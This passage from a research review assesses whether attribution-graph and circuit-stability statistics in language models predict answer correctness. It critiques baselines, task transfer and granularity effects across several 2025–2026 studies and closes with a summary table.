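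Graphs of correct answers had longer paths, higher density and a higher average degree than those of incorrect answers. Their hubs were also less concentrated, as measured by PageRank, which scores a vertex highly if other important vertices link to it. The pattern was similar in Qwen3 8B. Longer answers might explain the longer paths, because more tokens allow longer chains. They are less likely to explain the higher density, because density falls as a graph gains vertices unless the average degree rises too.

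A neural network trained on these graphs was 11.5% more accurate on average at spotting wrong answers than the model was when asked whether its own answer was right. That is a weak baseline, and the comparison didn't include predicting wrong answers from their length or with a classifier trained on activations.

Guo and colleagues also found that when the model answered correctly, its early layers passed more information between the words of the question. They therefore strengthened attention within the question, weakened early attention to the documents, and strengthened the question's later influence on the answer. Accuracy on 667 questions rose from 56.5% to 61.6%, or about 34 more correct answers. This gain is better evidence than a correlation, but they appear to have designed the changes by analysing the same 667 questions. The changes also targeted attention to the question, so the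 gain doesn't show that denser or deeper graphs produce better answers.

A smaller study, *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026), examined 57 failures at following instructions, writing code and solving maths problems, and analysed the attribution graphs of 23 of them in detail. No single structural measure separated the graphs into clear groups. With so few cases, a weak pattern would be easy to miss, and sorting failures into types is a different task from telling right answers from wrong ones. *CodeCircuit* (2026) extends the approach of Zhao and colleagues to computer code, with one graph per line. Its statistics also include the output probability and entropy, so it is again unclear how much the graph adds.

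### Comparing circuits across related tasks

How much a graph changes between versions of a task may also predict behaviour. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) argues that a model which has learned a general method should use the same circuit for all versions of a task. Sun scores each edge by how much ablating it changes performance, then computes the Spearman correlation between the edge scores for two versions of the task. If four edges rank 1, 2, 3, 4 in one version and 1, 4, 3, 2 in the other, the correlation is 0.2.

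Sun tested Gemma 2 2B on 64 versions of addition, varying the length of each number from one to eight digits. With a correlation of 0.6 as the threshold for similarity, the versions form about five families, such as sums with equally long numbers and sums in which the first number is longer. The model used different circuits depending on whether the longer number came first, even though order doesn't affect a sum. Its accuracy also differed, in some cases by more than 20%. The families depend on the threshold. At 0.4 there is only one, and most of the others appear between 0.58 and 0.79.

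A second experiment shows how hard it is to interpret such differences. Parentheses never change the answer to a Boolean expression that contains only "not", but Phi-1.5, a small model from Microsoft, used significantly different circuits when Sun added them, and its accuracy fell by 40%. The circuits also differed for expressions that also contain "and" or "or", where parentheses can change the answer, but accuracy hardly changed. Sun counts the difference as a fault in the first case and as correct behaviour in the second. That is reasonable, but it means the statistic can't predict performance by itself, because someone who understands the task must first decide whether the circuits should differ.

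Sun also found that prompting two larger models to reason in steps made their circuits more stable on sports questions and their answers more accurate. The task versions were random splits of the same questions, so stability here mostly measures how much the edge scores vary between samples, as Sun acknowledges.

### Which predictors pass the tests

Neural persistence fails at the first test. The other results are mixed:

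| Study | Simple baselines | Other granularity | New tasks | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | passes, but mostly without topology | not tested | mostly fails | two single-feature examples |
| Guo and colleagues | beats only the model's own judgement | not tested | similar pattern in three datasets, but no transfer test of the detector | raises accuracy by changing attention, not the graph's shape |
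| Sun | no comparison with simpler predictors | not tested | three kinds of task, but the meaning of stability varies | none on the circuit |
| Songdechakraiwut and Wu | beats an unsuitable baseline | not tested | three image datasets, each analysed separately | none |

None of the studies in the table tested a change of granularity, and Sun writes that its effect on circuit stability is unclear. Zhao and colleagues trained their transcoders further on chat data and got about the same scores, but this didn't change the number of features. There is good reason to expect a change of granularity to cause errors, because cross-layer transcoders gave shorter paths than per-layer ones on the same prompt. A classifier that had learned to treat short paths as a warning sign could therefore raise a false alarm when only the transcoder had changed. Researchers could check this by redrawing the graphs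 of Zhao and colleagues' labelled steps with another kind of transcoder and running the trained classifier on them.
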